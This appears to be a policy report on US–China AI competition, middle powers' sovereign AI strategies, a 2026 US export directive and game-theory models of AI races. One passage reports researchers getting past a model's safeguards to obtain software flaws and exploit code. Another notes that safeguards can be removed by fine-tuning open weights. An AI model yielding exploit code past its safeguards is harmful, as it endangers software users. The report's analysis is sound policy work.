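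China is better supplied with electricity, and even Anthropic counts cheap and abundant energy among the country's strengths. A company with plenty of power can make up for less efficient chips by running more of them, but only if it can get enough.

China also has many good researchers. Between 2021 and 2024, Tsinghua University had 643 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the most of any Chinese institution, followed by Peking University with 458. Tsinghua teachers and graduates founded Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. In May 2025, Recorded Future thought that the United States, which attracts more talent from abroad, still had an advantage, but that this advantage was shrinking.

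Some know-how reaches China illegally. In 2024 a court convicted a former employee of the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix who had printed confidential documents on chip manufacturing, probably to help her in a new job at Huawei. The conviction is stronger evidence than an intelligence allegation, but one person's case does not show how much China gains from espionage overall.

### Superintelligence or wide use

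China's published policies suggest that its government mainly wants good, cheap AI throughout the economy, though it could instead be trying to build superintelligence before the United States does. The "AI+" initiative promotes AI across the economy and government. The documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, who need small models for particular jobs more than they need the most capable model. Recorded Future likewise expects wide use to determine who benefits most from AI, and found that China led in patents for AI applications in many industries.

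Other evidence suggests larger ambitions. The 2017 plan called for world-leading AI theory as well as applications. Outside analysts at Recorded Future consider it almost certain that leaders in both countries see artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) as critical to national security, though they cite no statement from China's leaders to support this. Some company leaders are more open. At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu called superintelligence the ultimate goal.

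The models that Chinese companies build don't show whether China is pursuing superintelligence. A company might build a three-trillion-parameter model as a step towards superintelligence, but it might also want one to attract customers or to distil into smaller models for factories. Public evidence suggests that the state prioritises wide use of AI, while some of the companies want to go much further. Nobody outside the leadership knows whether the state would change course if it believed that the United States was about to build superintelligence.

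China's goal would affect what it might sign. If it mainly wants AI to be widely used, it would lose little under a limit set above today's models. If it wants superintelligence, such a limit would block its main goal, but it would also gain some assurance that the United States would not build superintelligence first.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Open-weight release helps Chinese companies spread their models at home and abroad. Customers can adapt the models and run them on their own machines, without worrying that a foreign supplier will cut them off. Open release also suits a developer with few chips, because whoever downloads a model supplies the chips to run it. The disadvantage is that other companies can sell access to the model without paying the developer. In May 2026 Anthropic thought Chinese developers were moving away from open release and keeping their best models to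 themselves, but Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro that November.

A company that offers a model only through its own servers can close accounts, add safeguards or switch the model off. It loses this control when it publishes the weights. People can download them and run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer, who does not know who has copies. Deleting the weights from a website does not affect copies already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model a little further.

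The need for chips only slightly limits who can run the largest models. If each parameter takes one byte, a model with three trillion parameters needs three terabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so 38 chips could hold the model and would cost about $1.2 million at 2025 prices. Many companies, universities and criminal groups could buy that many chips or rent them for a few hours. A model the size of GLM-5.4 would need only ten chips.

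An agreement would therefore come too late to contain any capability already in published weights. Governments could still forbid new releases and control large groups of chips, which would make it harder to run many copies or to train a much stronger model. But inspectors have no reliable way to find every copy of the weights, and a state that never joined could build its own models from the published ones. To keep a new capability from spreading, the parties would have to prevent every developer, in China or elsewhere, from publishing a model that has it.

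## How other states pursue frontier AI

Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from the United States and China. The nearest candidates elsewhere are Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses California's legal definition of a frontier model, which sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Mistral and Cohere were both below that threshold at the end of July 2026, based on estimated compute.

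Other governments spend heavily on AI. They host foreign data centres, adapt open-weight models, pool money with their neighbours or negotiate access to American systems, and many do several of these at once. Such programmes are usually called "sovereign AI", a term that can mean anything from full self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers. Most are far from self-sufficient. About 70 per cent of the projects in an index by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

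### Three national programmes

The United Arab Emirates relies on its alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has produced the Falcon family of open-weight models. It has also agreed with the United States on a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. In return, the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. If 10,000 H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, a campus of that size could power five million of them, a quarter of the frontier AI chips now in the world.

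They also bargained well. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers and capped chip imports for the middle tier. The Trump administration withdrew it in May. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht says the immediate reason was that the rule would have blocked an export deal with the Emirates. He considered this the only serious AI diplomacy until then by any state other than the two leaders.

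The European Union is pooling money through its InvestAI programme, which aims to raise €200 billion, partly for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Five gigafactories would together have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American site where SpaceXAI runs about 550,000. The EU would have to import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as in the United States. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a wider package worth €422 billion over ten years, covering chips, data centres, cloud services and software. It had not yet confirmed where the money would come from, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026).

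France has the EU's strongest AI developer, Mistral, which was in talks in June to raise $3.5 billion. Anthropic had raised $65 billion in May. In October, The Next Web reported that Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Size alone does not show how good a model is, but in Raschka's comparison five weeks later, the best open-weight model was still Chinese.

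India is less focused on reaching the frontier. The government supports Sarvam, whose models are trained on Indian languages and used in health care and education. India may get a lot of practical value from this approach, but the country depends on foreign money and hardware. The United Arab Emirates paid for a supercomputer set up in India in 2026, which runs on American chips.

### The American directive of June 2026

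Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for cyber defence.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). After the US government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June requiring licences before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off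 all users' access to both models that day.

The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence agencies. That rule covers particular countries, such as China and Russia, and the law firm knew of no precedent for applying it to every foreign person. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had said in three published opinions since 2009 that using cloud software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

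It is not clear that the danger justified the order. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. According to Tech Policy Press, officials may also have acted because they feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5 and could distil it. That would be a stronger reason for the order, but the account comes from a single source.

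Access came back in stages. On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access to the model, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

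On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to conditions that 9to5Mac quotes from the Commerce Secretary's letter. It would look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with the government on how to release future models. The company had also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often.

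Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, after nineteen days. Foreign organisations had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners with the US government, and The Decoder reported that it was unclear whether the EU would be included. Allied governments had lobbied for access, but the US government and Anthropic settled the terms between themselves.

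### Why denial encourages states to build at home

G7 leaders met in France a few days after the order. Newsday (2026) reported that President Macron urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. His prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said France must have its own tools. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

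A government can have good reason to react this way even if the cut-off was short. Suppose a country's hospitals gain €100 million a year by using an American model rather than a weaker domestic one, and a sudden cut-off would cost them €1 billion. If the government puts the chance of a cut-off at 1 per cent a year, the expected annual loss is €10 million, and the American model is the better choice. If a short cut-off leads it to raise that estimate to 15 per cent, the expected loss rises to €150 million, and the domestic model is the better choice.

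States have responded to this kind of risk before by developing their own alternatives. The United States kept the ability to deny others GPS in a crisis, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that this possibility was enough for Europe to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) describes how South Korea developed its own suppliers of chipmaking chemicals after Japan limited sales to it in 2019.

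These cases are better evidence that denial motivates states to catch up than that they will succeed. A navigation satellite is useful for many years, but a frontier model falls behind within months, so a state that copies one must keep spending to stay close. The Commission had presented its €422 billion package nine days before the June order, so the order did not create Europe's plans, but it gave supporters of such plans a concrete example. It will take a few years of budgets to see whether those plans get more money as a result.

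Countries can also avoid American control without building their own models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries worried about being cut off may turn to Chinese models, which would be easier than training a frontier model and could happen much faster. A US order meant to keep a capability from foreigners would then have sent some of them to the United States' main competitor.

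### What a state can control without a frontier model

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that matching the frontier is unrealistic for nearly every state. Training costs keep growing, supplying large data centres with power takes years, and few people have the necessary experience. A determined state can build a model as capable as last year's best, but its adversaries may have a better one by then.

They think states should aim to control how they use AI. A government could run open-weight or licensed models in its own data centres for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Adapting a model to a national language would cost less than $10 million, and a team to test models and train specialists would cost tens of millions a year. Governments also need laws that let them control their data and audit the systems they use. The cost estimates are rough, but a simple calculation supports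 the first. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 chips, and 64 chips would cost about $2 million at 2025 prices. Running a hundred copies for hospitals, ministries and power companies would therefore take about $200 million worth of chips.

The Emirates have money and energy, but the United States can stop further chip exports, and the Emirates could not quickly replace them, however much they spent. The EU could probably afford the hardware for one generation of models. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, so five would cost at most $25 billion, well within the €200 billion that InvestAI hopes to raise. The EU would have more trouble finding the people and replacing the hardware as quickly as American companies do.

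Woodward and Rogoyski are probably right that Europe will not match the leaders, but China's experience suggests that a follower can get closer than their argument implies. Z.ai came within months of the frontier in cybersecurity on a small fraction of Anthropic's compute spending. A European developer might manage something similar if it could hire enough skilled researchers and learn as much from stronger models as Z.ai did. Staying about a year behind the leaders seems possible for the EU, though not for most single states.

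The United Kingdom has no frontier AI developer of its own, but its AI Security Institute tests the best American and Chinese models and can judge their capabilities for itself. The country's public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold in a year, but its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws only about 5 megawatts, and a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Neither the testing nor the added computing capacity prevented British users from losing access to Fable 5 in June.

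An open-weight model on domestic chips would have kept running, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend one as a fallback. They admit it has weaknesses. China could stop publishing its best models, and in July there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese models. A state that has already stored the weights can keep using them, but it will fall further behind each month if no new models appear.

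Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), published four months before the order, makes the case for sovereign AI but, like Woodward and Rogoyski, does not recommend competing at the frontier. It offers four other strategies. A state can specialise in something others need, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines. It can align itself with one of the two leaders, like the Emirates, or share resources with other states, like the members of the EU. It can also hedge by mixing suppliers. Japan, for example, uses American chips and cloud services but invests in Japanese-language models for its government.

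The June order did the most damage to the strategy of alignment. It covered every foreign person, with no exception for the Emirates or treaty allies, and the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American. Chatham House had warned that states choosing alignment are betting on the superpower to stay willing to provide access, and had advised them to get written terms on when it may suspend access. Specialisation did not protect anyone in June either. The Dutch could in principle threaten to withhold ASML's machines, but such a threat takes time to work and would hurt a Dutch company. States that hedged with models they could run themselves were in the best position, at least for work that did not need the newest model.

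### What these states would want in return for renouncing frontier training

Most of these states are not close to training frontier models, so promising not to would change little for them today. But they would give up the option of trying later, and with it their bargaining position. Their reactions in June suggest that they would first ask for access that the leader cannot withdraw at will. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that allies seek published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies, and remedies if access is cut.

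A written promise might not be enough, because a government that sees an urgent threat may break it. The dependent states would then have reason to ask for model weights they could store and run at home. But thieves could steal the weights, and a state could keep them after leaving the agreement, as O'Keefe warned. The leader might be more willing to hand over an older model, which would keep essential services running during a dispute without giving away the leader's newest capabilities.

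These states would ask for more in return for joining if the agreement also banned new open-weight releases, because the ban would take away the fallback they can most easily afford. They would probably want a replacement, such as guaranteed chips for their own data centres and a part in testing the models they depend on.

France would have more to lose than India. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would not have affected any model Mistral had trained by July 2026. The limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would probably stop Mistral from training another model as large as Large 4, since Moonshot used about four times that much compute for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could also ask for more than their own AI programmes would justify, because any agreement to restrict chips needs cooperation from companies in those countries. Leicht warns that states left out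 of the benefits of AI might use such leverage to slow AI down, for example by restricting exports of ASML's machines.

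## Why the leaders expect others to catch up

Throughout 2026, leading American companies and officials have said that rivals will soon match the companies' current models. Several of them benefit from saying so, because it can help them sell a product, win support for export controls or justify building the next model. Their forecasts are still useful because they have seen unreleased models that outsiders cannot test, and because some of their claims can already be checked against what happened.

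### Forecasts and the interests behind them

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because the model had found previously unknown security flaws in every major web browser and operating system. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called it "not a special model". He expected other companies to have equally capable models soon, and open-source ones to come from China within a year and a half, according to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026). In May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that other AI companies were one to three months behind and Chinese models "maybe six to 12 months", as Lichtenberg reported in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (2026).

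China needed less time than Clark expected and, at least for hacking, about as much as Amodei guessed. About seven months after Mythos Preview appeared, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as the later Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

Anthropic sells models for cyber defence and campaigns for tighter chip controls, and a forecast that rivals will soon catch up makes both seem more urgent. A Chinese commentator quoted in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* mocked this as a sales pitch in which rivals are only six months to a year behind, but Mythos is ready now, so customers should pay Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more reason to stress the American lead. In April he dismissed a question suggesting that China was rapidly catching up, yet he put the lead at only three to six months, the Miami Herald reported. His estimate is therefore somewhat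 better evidence of what he believes, though he had just summoned Wall Street banks to a meeting about Mythos and may have wanted them to hurry.

Amodei also uses the forecast to explain why Anthropic builds frontier models. In January he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. Without that belief, he would find it hard to defend building a technology he considers so dangerous. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) again assumed that many actors can build powerful AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which explains why states will try but does not show that they will succeed.

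Companies' actions can be better evidence of what they expect than their statements. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies are now moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rely on different mathematics. They had planned to finish in several years and now aim for the first half of 2027. Such a hurried change is expensive, which suggests that they expect others to find the weaknesses. They also had other reasons to switch, since the US government was urging everyone to do so and future quantum computers will threaten the old standards.

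The government seems to have worried more about theft. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused. In their statement, they pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser to support continuing. They may well be right, but the argument also favours work that the government had asked them to stop.

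*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for caution in publishing discoveries that threaten existing systems, but against slowing the research itself. Goldwasser writes that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories. She won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her argument is strongest for mathematics, because anyone who understands a proof can use it, whereas a state also needs chips to build a frontier model.

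### How a breakthrough spreads

The leaders expect others to catch up partly because one developer's success shows the rest what is possible. Suppose there are ten promising ways to build a model that finds security flaws, each costs $100 million to try, and only one works. A developer that tries them in random order will spend $550 million on average, and its investors may give up after the third failure. A follower that has seen a rival succeed faces the same average cost, but its investors know that the search can succeed. If it also learns which method worked, it needs to spend only $100 million.

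The joint statement on cryptography gave outsiders some of this help. They now know that the weaknesses exist, are in the underlying mathematics, and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries secret.

Methods can then leak through theft, hiring or distillation, or other researchers can find them independently. Two companies separately found weaknesses in cryptography, and according to VandeHei, Google reported similar but lesser progress. The discovery therefore did not depend on one company's secret. But these companies have similar resources and hire from the same small pool of researchers, so their experience is weaker evidence of what a developer with a tenth of their compute could do.

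Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a follower without enough compute to match a model this year may be able to match it in two years. AI also helps with the research. Any good model can write code and run experiments, so a follower does not need the best one. Anthropic says that Chinese developers use American models for research and also distill them.

Together, these causes make it likely that a state with enough chips, skilled people and determination will eventually reach any capability the leader has demonstrated, but we cannot infer from them when this will happen. The leader also benefits from better algorithms and AI assistants, and usually has them first.

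### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model of a given capability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the leader, can train a better model with the compute it has. Developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread to others.

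Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100 units of compute today. The leader has 100 units, the follower has 10, and efficiency triples every year. After *t* years, the follower's chips do the work of 10 × 3^*t* of today's units. They reach 100 when *t* = log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. By then, the leader's chips do the work of 1,000 of today's units. The follower has gained the dangerous capability, but the leader still has ten times as much compute as the follower.

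The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times for yearly growth in efficiency. The delay would be 3.3 years at the low end of that range and 1.3 years at the high end. Recent followers such as Z.ai have been faster than either figure despite their small budgets, and copying probably explains part of the difference. The calculation assumes that each developer puts all its compute into one model and never buys more chips, but Anthropic uses much of its compute to serve customers, and both sides keep buying chips.

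The access effect weakens a fixed limit on compute over time. The performance effect means the leader will usually encounter a dangerous capability before others do, which gives it some warning. Pilz, Heim and Brown want the largest developers to test for such capabilities and share what they learn so that governments can prepare defences.

### How the lead could grow

Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing performance and China had 15 per cent. Anthropic cites an estimate that with stricter controls, the United States would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector. It argues that such an advantage compounds because compute helps developers find better algorithms, and that it compounds faster as AI models do more of the research.

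Anthropic illustrates this with two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened chip controls and blocked distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, the United States has left loopholes open and loosened controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then uses AI more widely in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap models and data centres abroad.

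These scenarios support policies that Anthropic was already asking for, and the company presents the longer lead as possible without deriving it from data. Even in the favourable scenario, China gets models in 2029 or 2030 that are comparable to the American models of 2028. Anthropic is describing a longer delay, which could keep growing.

Automated research could give the leader a larger advantage even if the follower were no further behind in time. Suppose the follower is six months behind when the leader's AI takes over research and triples the pace of progress. In the six months before the follower can do the same, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in eighteen. If the follower's pace then triples too, it is still six months behind in time, but it is three times as far behind in capability as before.

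If the follower has too few chips to run as many AI researchers as the leader, its pace might only double. In the year after it automates research, it would make progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace. The leader took eight months to make that much and reached that point ten months earlier, so the lag would have grown from six months to ten.

Secrecy could also slow followers, because the leading companies now hold back more than they did when OpenAI described GPT-3, and outsiders cannot distil a model they have no access to. The commentator quoted by ChinaTalk said Mythos was the first model not made immediately available to outside developers, and called the belief that Chinese companies would soon catch up an "illusory assumption".

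So far, secrecy and the compute gap have not clearly widened the lead. In AISI's tests, the gap in hacking ability held steady from July to December. But the American rule on overseas data centres took effect only in November, and no developer has yet shown what happens when AI does nearly all the research. The evidence favours expecting China to catch up on capabilities that exist today, but it is a much weaker guide to superintelligence.

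Other states have weaker prospects. Segal argues that if development keeps requiring enormous amounts of money, power and compute, and AI begins to improve itself rapidly, the middle powers may never catch up.

### Delaying the inevitable

An agreement may seem pointless if others will catch up anyway. Amodei came close to this view in January, when he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody had a meaningful way to stop them.

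His conclusion assumes that the followers are free to continue, so it doesn't settle what would happen under a treaty that also bound China. If inspectors could check that China complied, the leader would stop producing new models to copy and China would stop training its own. A secret project could still use published methods and existing chips, but progress would probably be slower than it is today.

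The argument also assumes that a delay is worth little. In May, Amodei himself treated the Chinese lag as time to repair software. He said Mythos had found almost 300 flaws in the Firefox browser and probably tens of thousands elsewhere, and that developers had fixed only a small fraction. Suppose there are 30,000 flaws and developers fix 2,000 a month. If attackers get a comparable model after six months, 18,000 flaws remain, and delaying them another six months cuts that number by two-thirds, to 6,000.

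In January, Amodei already wanted to gain time by denying chips to authoritarian states for a few years so that democracies could build AI more carefully. By September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement of AI models so that work on the risks could keep up. He had come to put more value on time, but he still expected others to build AI and warned that not building it might leave it to authoritarian powers.

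The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, goes much further. Axios' *First look* reports that the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence, but wants to delay it until 2040 through a verified slowdown between the United States and China. Under the plan, companies in several countries would continue to advance, slowly and in the open. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, says this would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it creates.

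This plan assumes that governments and researchers would use the time well, and that no state outside the agreement would overtake its members. It also has to address any further chip production and better research methods in the meantime, which could let a state that broke out in 2035 move much faster than one that broke out today.

A lead may also help the United States reach an agreement. Anthropic argues that a commanding lead would give the United States leverage over China on AI governance and trade, and that safety talks have the best prospects when the American lead is large. The leader can offer restraint, chips or access to its models, all of which lose value to China as it catches up. But a government is least willing to give up its lead when that lead is large. It may become willing to bargain only when the lead is nearly gone and it has less to offer.

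### Why a follower might wait

China may see little reason to sign an agreement while it expects to catch up. A freeze would keep it in second place, and it could hope for better terms after closing the gap.

Suppose an agreement now is worth 50 points to China. Catching up without one is worth 80, and falling far behind is worth 10. If China thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of catching up, waiting is worth 66 points, and it should wait. If it thinks the chance is only 40 per cent, waiting is worth 38, and it should sign. The break-even point is about 57 per cent.

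Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that if China is confident it can follow quickly, perhaps by stealing model weights, it has no need to risk sabotaging American AI projects to stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, which would make waiting seem even safer.

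Waiting could be a mistake. Delaney notes that China might have too little compute to compete even with stolen copies of the best American models, and that a small lead could grow quickly once AI automates research. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence.

American statements about the gap may therefore affect China's choice. Bessent's estimate of three to six months gives Beijing a reason to wait. If it believed the lead was two years, it might instead spend more on chips, steal more or sabotage data centres. But Delaney thinks a China worried enough to resort to sabotage would probably also accept limits on its own AI development if the United States slowed down too.

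## Game-theory models of racing, restraint and bargains

Whether a state should sign an agreement, wait or race depends on what its rival will do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. A modeller gives each player a few options, assigns a number (a payoff) to each outcome for how much each player values it, and looks for stable outcomes, in which neither player would gain by changing only its own choice.

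### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Two states, A and B, can each race towards superintelligence or hold back. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

State A does better by racing whatever state B does. It gets 12 rather than 10 if B holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if B races. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 10 if both held back. Even if B convinced A that it would hold back, A would still race to get 12. To avoid this outcome, the states need to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty of more than 2 points for racing.

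Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust game instead. In their example, racing against a state that holds back is worth only 2:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now wants to do whatever B does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and assurance alone can move the states from racing to restraint. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that B will too. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, A would need to be more than 50 per cent sure. So even in a trust game, states may need inspections before they are confident enough to hold back.

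The two tables differ only in what a state gets by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman think it gets little, because a nuclear-armed rival might attack before the project succeeded, the developers might lose control of the system, and the few people who controlled it could overthrow their own government. They argue that all three dangers would be severe if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, as people who favour a race usually assume it would.

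This is a good reply to people who share the assumption, but it does not show that governments see the payoffs this way. A government that trusts its engineers may still prefer a monopoly to shared restraint. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5 per cent would reverse the choice.

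### Trading safety for speed

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

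A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. The value of a rival's safe win depends on "enmity". At full enmity, a team considers it as bad as a disaster. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
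| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Races are safer when teams are less hostile to each other, and usually more dangerous when there are more teams. The danger from additional teams is an argument for non-proliferation even if the remaining teams keep racing. Knowing more about rivals' capabilities can also increase the danger. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risks, so a very careless team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams know each other's capabilities, even a strong leader takes risks if the second team is close behind.

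*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that this last result depends on how much luck is involved. In Armstrong's model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let a lower score sometimes win, and use "decisiveness" to mean how strongly the score determines the winner. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities becomes more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness rises above about 6, the level at which a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 65 per cent of the time. Below that level, public knowledge is safer because cutting corners gains a state little, and a state that knows it is far behind has less reason to take risks.

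British and American institutes publish test results for Chinese models, with an uncertain effect on the race. Early on, the results could calm a leader that overestimates its rival. If superintelligence seemed close and a few weeks could decide who built it, results showing a gap that small could push both sides to skip safety tests.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The case fits the model but does not test it, because they chose it as an illustration.

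They also consider races in which the loser can also cause a disaster, for example by testing a dangerous system before the winner finishes. Risk is higher in these races, partly because each state benefits less from its own caution. This version may fit AI better, since a follower a few months behind would probably be testing very similar systems.

### When the leader pauses and the follower races

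In both of these models, a disaster is never worse for a state than a hated rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that limit, since human extinction would be worse than losing a competition. In their game, two states each choose to race or pause. Four quantities determine what they do:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in compute, research and wealth.
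- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control is how bad a catastrophe would be, compared with a safe win worth 1. A cost of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty is meant to reflect doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas, one state always does, and uncertainty only sets how much luck decides which.

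In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins has none. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. But the surveys did not compare racing with pausing, so the 15 per cent is an assumption.

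The game has four possible outcomes. Both states pause if they consider a catastrophe terrible enough ("Safe Harmony"), and both race if they consider it mild enough ("Preemption"). In between, closely matched states play a trust game ("Trust"), but if one state is well ahead, it may pause while the follower races ("Subversion").

According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, two equal states with a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1 both race if the harm from lost control is below 1.59 and both pause if it is above 8.86. Between these values they play a trust game, in which they could agree to pause but each would need to believe that the other would do so.

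The leader now has an advantage of 0.2, and the cost of lost control is 2. Racing is worth 0.15 on the same scale as the advantage, so the follower can make up most of the gap by racing. If both race or neither does, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time. If only the follower races, its chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent.

A state that races and wins gets 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55 on average. Losing to a state that paused is worth 0, and losing to one that raced is worth −0.15 × 2 = −0.30. Weighting these values by each side's chance of winning gives the following payoffs, with the leader's first:

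| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

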